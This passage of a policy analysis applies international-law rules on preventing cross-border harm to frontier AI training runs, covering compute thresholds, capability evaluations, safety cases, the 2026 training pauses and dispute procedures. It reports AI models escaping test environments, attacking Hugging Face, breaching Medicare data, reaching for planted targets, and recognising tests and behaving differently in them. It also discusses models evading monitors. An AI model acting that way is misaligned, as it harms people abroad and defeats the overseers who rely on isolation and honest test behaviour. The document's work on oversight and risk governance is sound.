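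The Astra case also shows how much depends on how the developer reads its own rules. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it paused some of Astra's development and continued other parts under stricter controls, and on 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework. On 28 August, four days before it published the designation, it restarted the large run it had paused. OpenAI can reply that it had put new safety and security requirements in place by then. That may be reasonable, but the same company had tested the model, interpreted the result and decided what its rules required.

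### Why a low score may be misleading

Testers see only the abilities they manage to draw out of a model, a process called elicitation. If they write poor instructions, give the model few tools or stop it early, it may fail at a task that a more persistent user could get it to do. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It considered the risk that it had greatly underestimated the model's abilities to be low.

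A state can demand better elicitation of a model's capabilities. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons, since otherwise a test would mostly measure how well the model refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find better techniques. Spending more on elicitation before release cannot completely remove that uncertainty.

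Test suites also become saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly everything in them. ExploitBench could not have distinguished Astra from a model twice as capable. METR had a related problem in June, when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three incompatible figures, which it did not regard as robust. Officials enforcing a licence that allowed training up to a certain time horizon would have had no way to choose among the three.

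Testers can respond by building harder tests, as OpenAI did with its 20 recent flaws, or by moving to real software, which always contains more flaws. But harder tests take time to build, and the newest models may solve them at once, as they did with AISI's Zero Energy network. Saturation matters less to a state that only wants to know whether a danger exists, since a model that solves every task has shown the ability. But it makes the next run harder to judge, because testers can no longer measure how quickly the ability is growing.

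Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic says one limitation of its risk analysis is that this may be more common than the company believes.

Who runs the tests also matters. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, people who rely on published information usually cannot tell the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Even basic facts about a company's testing staff can be in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its framework, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

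Independent testers are gaining more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. They may see unfinished checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so outsiders will be able to look for problems during training.

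The terms of these agreements limit what the public will learn. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but considers it weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The evaluators don't act for a government, so a state could use their reports but would still have to make its own finding.

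### From a laboratory task to harm in another country

Suppose a model answers difficult virology questions better than most experts. The state still has to work out whether this ability would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, whether anyone would try, and whether an outbreak would reach other countries. Experiments can test the first question, and a randomised trial has examined it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. From June to August 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic material. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest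 difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that these models, despite impressive scores on written questions, were not a reliable substitute for laboratory skill, but it is weak evidence that AI gives no help. Only about nine people in the two groups completed the sequence, too few to detect a moderate difference, and the range for individual tasks runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of success. Participants may also have learned to use the models better since then, as many people have. For Run B, the hypothetical general-purpose model that might help a small group start an epidemic, the result is a reason to lower the estimated probability of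 that harm somewhat, but not to zero.

The trial was also slow. It lasted a summer, and its results appeared about half a year later, after developers had released newer models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. A state that required this kind of evidence before making a finding would be judging models that developers had already replaced.

For cyberattacks, tests resemble the actual harm more closely, because both take place on computers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated them high severity. The model also helped to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Linux runs a large share of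 the world's servers, so an attacker could use the same flaws against systems in another country.

To use a working software exploit against a hospital, an intruder must get into the hospital's network, avoid anyone watching it, and do both before the hospital repairs the flaw. AISI's hardest simulated network had no human defenders, so a success there is less alarming than the same success against a well-staffed security team. But many real networks have weaker security than a test built to be difficult, and in 2026 models under evaluation entered real systems abroad without being asked to.

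A state would be wrong to interpret evaluation scores the same way for every danger. A high score on biology questions has to be combined with evidence about physical work, whereas realistic hacking tasks are already close to the act that would cause the harm.

### What a negative result can and cannot show

If a test finds no dangerous ability, its value depends on how likely it was to detect one that was there. In the earlier example, officials gave a planned model a 20 per cent chance of being able to disable a foreign hospital's network. Suppose testers examine a checkpoint with a test that detects the ability in 80 per cent of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of those that do not. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 20 to 5 per cent. If poor elicitation reduces the detection rate to 40 per cent, the chance falls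 only to about 14 per cent.

If there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone misuses the ability or the model escapes, the risk of an attack falls from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent with the good test and to about 0.7 per cent with the poor one. A state could reasonably disregard a 0.25 per cent risk if the worst outcome were a few days of repairs, but perhaps not if many patients could die.

A short run of failures is also poor evidence of safety. If a model fails all ten attempts on the 32-step network, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that its success rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

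A negative result is much more convincing if the model fails early. A model that can't get past the first few of the 32 steps, even with strong tools, generous limits and many attempts, is very unlikely to take over a real network in its present form. Most small or specialised models, including Run C, the translator of appliance manuals, would probably fail this way, and a state could dismiss them with little testing. Models that complete most of a task and fail near the end are harder to judge, because they might succeed with a better tool or a few more weeks of training.

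In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain negative result, because the developer does the extra work without anyone first having to prove that the model is dangerous.

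A clean result for one model is also weak evidence about its successor. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI simulated the evaluation during which the attack had happened and planted targets to tempt the models. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public safeguards, tried to reach them in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Later that month, news emerged that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits. Both findings may be correct, since the clean result concerned one model in one simulated setting that OpenAI had built.

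The result may not stay valid even for the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. It recommends that findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A state could do the same in an authorisation by accepting a negative result only for a named checkpoint, with specified tools and a maximum amount of further training, and requiring a new test if the developer went outside any of these limits.

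Evaluations cannot rule out dangers they do not test for. Anthropic's February policy had no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a model could have stayed below every threshold in it and still broken into a foreign hospital's computer systems. If a state relied on such a result and harm followed, it would have to explain why a properly informed observer would not have asked which dangers the tests covered.

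## How could the three tools be combined?

A state can make up for some weaknesses of compute thresholds, forecasts and evaluations by using them in stages. Officials can use a simple check at the planning stage to decide which training runs need a detailed assessment, and can later overturn their initial conclusions if evidence from the run contradicts them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an early version of such a procedure. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs and later submit a risk assessment before each run. In time they might also need a regulator's approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Release would require a separate decision. Belfield ties these duties to training compute.

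### Screening at the planning stage

The developer would first send the authority a short notice of the planned run, giving the expected compute and answering the questions already suggested for a screening form, such as whether the model will have access to outside networks. Heim and Koessler, like Belfield, favour compute as the first filter. For the forecast, officials would compare the test results of the developer's latest model with the safety margin.

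The authority would flag a run if any one of the three tools gave cause for concern. It would give written reasons for each run it did not flag, which Costa Rica lacked for its road.

Belfield expects the burden to be small because only a few companies can do frontier runs, each does one or two a year, and they already assess risks when they plan. That was a fair estimate in 2024, but a notice duty that also covered specialised models and further training would apply to many more developers, though most of them would only have to submit the form.

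Some developers might not send the notice. Belfield cites a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run could not answer in time, and the auditor would learn nothing else about the work on it.

### A safety case for the flagged runs

For a flagged run, Belfield suggests that the developer submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators already prepare such documents, called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development decisions, including those about training and fine-tuning. In its sketches of such arguments, Anthropic describes the ideal conclusion as a bound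 on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system, and expects a full case to run to hundreds of pages. Article 2 of the Prevention Articles calls for a similar estimate, but one that also covers harm far below a catastrophe.

In an invented safety case for a reinforcement learning run, the developer estimates a 10 per cent chance that its agents will try to leave the test environment, a 5 per cent chance that they then get out, and a 10 per cent chance that monitors then fail to stop them in time. Multiplying these gives a 0.05 per cent chance of an uncontrolled escape, or 1 in 2,000. But a model that can defeat the isolation may also be good at evading the monitors. If the monitors failed half the time in such cases, the chance would rise to 1 in 400. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's isolation failed and its leaders also misjudged the warning signs, so a reviewer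 should be suspicious of a safety case that treats the layers of protection as independent.

OpenAI proposed its own version for frontier reinforcement learning runs on 28 September 2026. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes a procedure in which the training team writes the safety case, covering alignment training, isolation and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and each of them can veto the run.

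OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, 2026).

A state could use most of this procedure, but it would have to add a reviewer who does not work for the developer, because the Commission expected a public authority to evaluate the assessment. That reviewer would probably find the dissenting report most useful. If the assessment confirmed the risk, notification and the waiting period would follow.

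### Conditions and stopping points

An authorisation could set a compute ceiling and name the points at which the developer must stop and test. OpenAI's first safety framework set similar testing points. According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, the company planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled.

Tests at each doubling of compute are furthest apart late in the run, where they matter most. If testing starts at 10^24 operations and the run ends at 3.2 × 10^25, the last test before the end comes at 1.6 × 10^25, with half the compute still to be used. A state should therefore add stopping points based on what the model can access, most importantly one before it first receives tools.

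Between these points, the developer needs a rule for stopping at once. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the model use it monitors. The September guidelines go further and call for a run to pause automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. They also call for tamper-proof records of what agents do, so that a model cannot hide its actions and investigators can rely on the logs.

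The conditions can become stricter as the danger increases. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, and also during development for Critical models, whether or not it plans to release them. This resembles the Commission's view that the standard of care rises with the hazard.

### Reassessment after major changes

Article 6 requires a new authorisation for a major change, so the permit should say which changes count as major. Candidates are compute above the ceiling, a new tool or network connection, use of the model by the developer's own staff, a decision to publish its parameters, and any escape by the model. Similarly, OpenAI's guidelines require the company to start a prepared plan to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

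OpenAI also reviews models between stages. For Astra, it introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. A state could require the developer to send it the results of such reviews. It could then limit its own decisions to the changes named in the permit, since examining every new checkpoint itself would delay work that doesn't affect the risk.

### The pauses of 2026

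A developer has already singled out one run before it began. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

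OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The hold used all three tools in a rough form. OpenAI held its largest run, had evidence from Astra about what its models could do, and used small runs to predict how the large one would behave. It did not publish the size of the run or the results that satisfied it, and no outside authority had to agree. It continued smaller runs during the hold, although the research model mainly responsible for the July attack was no larger than some released models.

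The finding did not last long. The Greek news site InfoCom reports that on 20 September, 23 days after the restart, one of OpenAI's advanced models used a wrong setting to get online, and the company stopped training for the rest of the month. Even a good assessment before a run might have missed that error, so the procedure also needs stopping points.

OpenAI has since decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated online environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier doubted that a company acting alone would gain enough safety to justify the trouble. He argued that cutting data centres off would in effect mean moving research teams into them. Using stored copies avoids part of that problem. According to InfoCom, Anthropic had begun restricting its newer models' access to the open internet two weeks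 before OpenAI's announcement.

The pauses were expensive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the security work "incurred great cost", in OpenAI's words, and that experts estimate the compute for investigating the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate leaves out the lost research time, which was probably worth much more.

### How many risky runs would slip through?

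Officials also have to decide in advance what to do when two tests disagree. Suppose, using invented rates, that Test A flags 90 per cent of risky runs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, while Test B flags 80 per cent of risky runs and wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose also that the tests make their errors independently.

If the state acts only when both tests flag a run, it catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of risky runs. If one flag is enough, it misses only the runs that escape both tests, or 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent, and catches the other 98 per cent. In a year with two risky runs, a state that requires both flags has a 0.72², or about 52 per cent, chance of catching both runs.

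The table applies each rule to 50 runs, of which 2 are risky and 48 are harmless.

| Rule for flagging a run | Risky runs caught | Chance of missing at least one of the two | Harmless runs flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A alone | 90 per cent | 19 per cent | about 5 |
| Test B alone | 80 per cent | 36 per cent | about 10 |
| Both tests must flag it | 72 per cent | 48 per cent | about 1 |
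| Either test is enough | 98 per cent | 4 per cent | about 13 |

Requiring an assessment after a single flag produces about 24 more false alarms for each additional risky run that the state catches. If an unnecessary assessment cost 5 million dollars, each additional catch would cost 120 million. Run A, the invented model that breaks into foreign hospitals, would do 12 million dollars of damage on average, a tenth of that cost. Run B, which might help to start an epidemic, would cause 200 deaths on average. If the assessment removed the danger, catching Run B would cost 600,000 dollars per expected death. American regulators routinely accept costs of several million dollars to prevent one death.

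This comparison is only a rough guide, because the developer bears the burden of false alarms while people abroad, who had no say, suffer the harm. But it gives practical meaning to a duty of care that rises with the hazard. Where a disaster is plausible, one flag should be enough to delay a run. Where the worst plausible outcome is a few days of repairs, a state could reasonably ask for a second sign first. The state should fix the rule before it sees any results, so that officials can't pick the rule that gives the answer they want.

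A false alarm also becomes more burdensome at each stage. At screening, the developer has to answer a few more questions, and the assessment costs perhaps a few million dollars. Notification could leave a computing cluster idle for six months. A 4 billion dollar cluster that lasts four years would lose 500 million dollars of its value in that time, though the developer could reduce the loss by using it for other work. It therefore makes sense to accept one sign of danger at screening but expect firmer evidence before notification, which causes the longest delay.

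A staged procedure misses more risky runs if each stage examines only those flagged by the one before. If each of three stages caught 90 per cent of the risky runs that reached it, together they would catch only 73 per cent. Allowing any one of several grounds to flag a run at screening reduces this loss. If screening caught 98 per cent of risky runs and the assessment recognised 95 per cent of those, the state would find 93 per cent of all risky runs.

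Real tests also miss some of the same runs. A compute threshold and a forecast based on compute would both underestimate a distilled model. If Test B missed every run that Test A missed, acting on a flag from either test would catch only 90 per cent of risky runs, and the state would have a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one of two. The second test should therefore use different evidence, such as an attempt by specialists to break the developer's isolation.

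### Before training or only before release?

Few existing or proposed rules put a public decision where the Prevention Articles put it.

| Rule | When the decision falls | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention Articles | Before the activity starts, and again after major changes | The State of origin | Not a treaty; some parts may be custom |
| EU AI Act | Notice can come before training, but restrictions apply to the market | The European Commission | In force |
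| White House review framework | Before public release | Unclear; companies take part voluntarily | Nearly final in July 2026 |
| House FRONTIER Act | When an "imminent catastrophic risk" arises, including during development | The US commerce secretary | In committee in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | When a threat is imminent | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Draft of October 2026 |
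| OpenAI's guidelines | Before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues | The company's senior leaders | Voluntary |

EU officials can learn of a run early. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company handles its duties in Europe and California, covers externally deployed models and only some risks from internal ones.

The White House framework has stayed vague. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary as open questions. A review before public release would also not cover models that a company never releases.

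The FRONTIER Act has a firmer legal basis. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The audits and reports would give the state much of the information it needs for screening.

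Anthropic's draft would allow a suspension only for an imminent threat of harm above the thresholds it shares with California's SB 53. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a threat to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to act. No other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Involving a judge protects developers from political interference, and the 72-hour limit makes reporting quick. But developers would pay the evaluators, although the payment would not depend on the findings, and Anthropic would be subject to the rules it drafted.

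The word "imminent" makes both American bills unsuitable as the only safeguard. Before training, no model exists that could pose an imminent threat, so an official could not stop even Run B at the planning stage. Legislators may fairly object that a power to halt private research based on a forecast is open to abuse. The Prevention Articles require the state to look for the risk and attach conditions to the run, but they do not require a halt.

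The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut their systems down, which is a useful condition for any authorisation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose banning the development of superintelligence, which they define partly as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance. To enforce that ban before training, officials would have to rely on capability forecasts.

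None of these federal bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. The Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) find in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form their AI policy will take.

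### A common international line

If every state ran its own procedure, a company could move its training to the state with the least demanding one. Several proposals would therefore set a common limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide ceiling on training compute, called a Compute Pause Button. Limits built into chips, licences, a global chip register, and controls on chip production and export would enforce it. One of the paper's writers works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

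They choose compute over evaluations because tests cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of. Evaluations would help adjust the ceiling. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, an expert panel would lower the ceiling. A single state could use the same method to keep its notification threshold up to date.

Belfield proposes building on national regulation. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that each country's rules met common standards, and countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

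If a treaty set a ceiling, international law would prohibit the runs above it, so the Prevention Articles would no longer cover them. A party that allowed a prohibited run would breach the treaty itself. The Articles would continue to govern the runs below the ceiling.

One objection to a compute ceiling is that it could prohibit far more models than individual authorisation would. A ceiling of 10^25 operations, which Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible starting point, would have prohibited all 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, including the video generators. However, a common rule makes it easier for each company to be cautious. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI wants shared capability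 thresholds that developers may pass only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. It has not yet said where the thresholds should lie.

Evasion is a more serious difficulty. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for huge clusters, and both trends have since continued. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that many of the hardware controls are not ready. Limits on cluster size are also not enough, because a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, another figure they cite, would pass 10^25 in less than three days at 40 per cent of its top speed. Inspectors would have to know how long the cluster had worked on one model. Still, the chip industry is unusually concentrated, which makes evasion harder. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while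 each type of nuclear-related equipment under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

The remaining objection is lock-in. A number in a treaty may become outdated, judging by the 13-year wait for Espoo's revised list, unless a panel can change it without a new ratification. A ceiling could also freeze the present ranking of companies and countries, because those that had already trained models above it would keep them, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left five states with recognised nuclear weapons. Belfield's agency would have a mandate to share access and benefits, but his import rule would leave most countries dependent on the few that make the chips. Standards written by the leading companies raise a similar concern. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz reports and welcomes a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to found a joint standards body by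 early 2027.

States could agree on a threshold with more modest consequences, requiring each state to screen any run above it and tell the others that it has done so. A badly chosen threshold would then lead to some unnecessary notices or miss some runs that national screening might still catch. States could also negotiate this threshold without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because a duty to screen a run does not commit them to stopping it.

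## What can another state do if it disagrees?

A state that screens a training run and finds no risk of significant harm abroad does not have to notify anyone under Article 8 of the Prevention Articles. If another state learns of the run and believes the run endangers it, that state can challenge this finding under Article 11, but the State of origin keeps the final decision.

### The second look

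A state that has "reasonable grounds to believe" that an activity may involve a risk of significant harm to it can start the procedure by asking the State of origin to notify it and share the assessment. The request must include a documented explanation. In paragraph (3) of its commentary to Article 11, the International Law Commission called for a "serious and substantiated belief", because the request may lead to a suspension. But the requesting state only needs solid evidence that the activity *may* involve a risk, much like the "plausible indications" that oblige a state to investigate.

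The Commission described the request as asking the State of origin to take a "second look". The request does not imply a breach, since that State may have assessed the activity in good faith and reached a different conclusion.

Vague fears of harm have also failed to persuade a court. *International courts versus compliance mechanisms* recounts how Hungary suspended its part of a joint dam project on the Danube in 1989 because it feared for the river's water and wildlife. The International Court of Justice did not accept that ecological necessity entitled Hungary to end its treaty with Czechoslovakia, but it told the parties to "look afresh" at the power plant's effects on the environment.

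If the State of origin still sees no duty to notify, it must reply within a reasonable time with a documented explanation. If the other state is not satisfied, the two must promptly enter into consultations and agree at the start how long these should last. Article 10 lists factors they should weigh, including whether the state at risk will share the cost of prevention and what standards it applies to comparable activities at home. A state that lets its own companies train models without supervision would have a weak case against another state that does the same.

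During the consultations, the state at risk can ask for "appropriate and feasible" measures and, where appropriate, for a suspension of the activity for a reasonable period. The Commission did not explain how long a reasonable period is or who decides whether a suspension is appropriate. For a training run, cutting the model's connection to outside networks or adding monitors would usually cost much less than stopping. By the earlier figures, a 4 billion dollar cluster costs about 83 million dollars for each month it is idle.

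If the consultations fail, the State of origin may go ahead. In paragraph (10) of its commentary to Article 9, the Commission reasoned that any other rule would give the state at risk a veto. It recalled the warning in the Lake Lanoux award that such a state might paralyse negotiations in bad faith. The State of origin must still take the interests of the state at risk into account, and that state keeps any rights it has under international law.

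### Secrets and the burden of proof

Under Article 14, the State of origin may withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The Commission called this a narrow exception. The State of origin must still provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm.

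A state could reasonably refuse to hand over a frontier model's parameters, its training methods, or any test answers that would help someone build a weapon. It would find it harder to justify not disclosing that the model had escaped from a test environment, because this reveals little about how the developer built the model. Even so, the other state might receive a conclusion without the evidence needed to check it.

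A June 2001 draft of the International Law Commission's commentary would have helped a state that disagrees. Paragraph (21) on Article 3 placed a greater burden of proof on the State of origin, when it had to show that it had complied, than on the complaining states. The final commentary to Article 3 ends at paragraph (18) and omits this rule, so a state cannot rely on it. The burden of proof is now mentioned only in a footnote to the commentary on Article 1, where the Commission notes that different standards apply to state responsibility and to liability.

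Judges have divided the burden of proof. In the San Juan River cases, Nicaragua had to prove that Costa Rica's road caused harm, while Costa Rica had to show that it had made an environmental assessment. The *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 may also help a state that lacks access to the evidence. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, and the International Court of Justice accepted that a victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state has exclusive control of the territory. A court could reason similarly about a closed data centre, though the harm in *Corfu Channel* had already happened.

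### The inquiry into the Bystroe canal

If consultations do not resolve the dispute, Article 19 requires the states to agree on a peaceful means of settling it, such as mediation, arbitration or a court. If they cannot agree on one within six months, either can call for an impartial fact-finding commission. Each side nominates one member, and those two choose a chairperson from a third country. If one side does not nominate a member within three months, the other can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a single person to act as the commission. Such commissions can usually hear witnesses and visit sites. The states must consider the report in good faith, but it does not bind them.

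An uncooperative state could delay the start of an inquiry by nine months, which is longer than many training runs. Because the Prevention Articles are not a treaty, a state also cannot force another to accept an Article 19 commission.

The Espoo Convention has its own inquiry procedure, which Romania used against Ukraine. In 2004, Ukraine began dredging the Bystroe branch of the Danube Delta to open a shipping route to the Black Sea. Romania complained that Ukraine had not followed the Convention first, and Ukraine replied that the Convention did not apply to work on its own territory. According to a summary published by the news site Scoop, an inquiry commission of Ukrainian, Romanian and independent experts unanimously found that it did apply, because the dredging was likely to have a significant adverse impact across the border. The experts expected the loss of floodplains where fish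 spawn and birds nest, harm to fish from sediment downstream, and muddier water where Ukraine dumped the dredged material at sea.

The experts were deciding whether the risk was great enough for the duties to apply, which is the same kind of question that Article 11 raises. Ukraine's argument about territory failed, even though a Ukrainian expert took part. An American argument that a training run takes place entirely in American data centres should fail for the same reason.

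But the answer came in July 2006, about two years after dredging began, and Ukraine did not stop. A dredger returned on 4 November to clear silted-up sections, according to *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) by the ICPDR, the international commission that protects the Danube. The Espoo Convention has no sanctions for such a case. By early 2008, the two sides had moved towards cooperation, according to the ICPDR's *Finding a common ground for international cooperation* (2008). That year the parties to the Convention found Ukraine in breach and issued a caution, as the Ukrainian organisation Environment-People-Law recounts. They told Ukraine to repeal the decisions it had taken without consulting its neighbours and to negotiate an agreement with Romania.

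An inquiry of that length could not affect a training run that lasts a few months, though its findings could apply to the developer's next one. The evidence would also be harder to obtain than in a river dispute, where experts can measure sediment and survey habitats from either bank. Experts on AI would need the developer's test results and logs, and perhaps the model itself.

### What another state could find out

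A state outside the country of training has four main sources of evidence about a planned run.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests | What the developer's latest public model can do and how it has misbehaved | The next model, and models the developer never releases |
| Tests by the state's own AI institute | The same abilities, measured independently | Models the developer does not share |
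| Chip and power data | How much compute a site could supply | What the developer uses it for |
| Past incidents | Failures of isolation or monitoring | Whether the developer has fixed them |

Chip and power data are the weakest of these on their own. Suppose grid records show that a data centre draws 150 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site holds about 100,000 chips. By the earlier hardware calculation, that many chips could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which is above the American thresholds. But the same chips could be used to answer customers' questions, and a large training run is not necessarily dangerous. A request based only on this estimate would probably amount to the vague apprehension that the Commission wanted to exclude.

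A combination of sources could meet the standard. In the autumn of 2026, Australia could have asked the United States about OpenAI's next large run and cited the Medicare breach, the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's own finding that Astra had reached the Critical level, and the British tests in which Astra broke into a hardened network. It could also have added information that the United States lacked, such as which of its hospitals depend on outdated software. The Commission noted in paragraph (1) of its commentary to Article 4 that a state at risk may know best which features of an activity could damage it most.

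OpenAI might reply that it had since improved its isolation and monitoring. The United States could cite this in its documented explanation, but the improvements would not make Australia's original grounds unreasonable.

The harder problem is finding out that a run is planned. OpenAI chose to disclose the hold on its largest run, but developers do not normally have to tell other countries their plans. Almost any country could also claim to be at risk from a model that operates online, so a State of origin might receive dozens of requests about one run. The Commission expected most cases to involve only a few states. When information concerns many states, it suggested sharing the information through international organisations. The states' AI institutes could similarly prepare one joint request.

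### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, the company that caused it. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI has said it learned of the June breach only in August. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that cites the Australian broadcaster ABC. That was twelve weeks after the breach and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it.

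Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not. According to a press report republished by Head Topics, OpenAI's notice arrived through a low-level public email inbox a week after the deputy prime minister met the company's chief executive.

Article 17 requires the State of origin to notify others of an emergency "without delay", meaning as soon as the State learns of it. The Medicare breach was probably too minor to count as an emergency. Even in a serious case, the duty falls on the State, so the rule works only if the developer has to tell its own government. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notifying was up to them.

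The Australian government ordered a Rapid Review, led by the prime minister's department. The review made 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour by AI agents, with fixed deadlines. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, another recommendation was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. The government accepted all 18 but has not released the full report.

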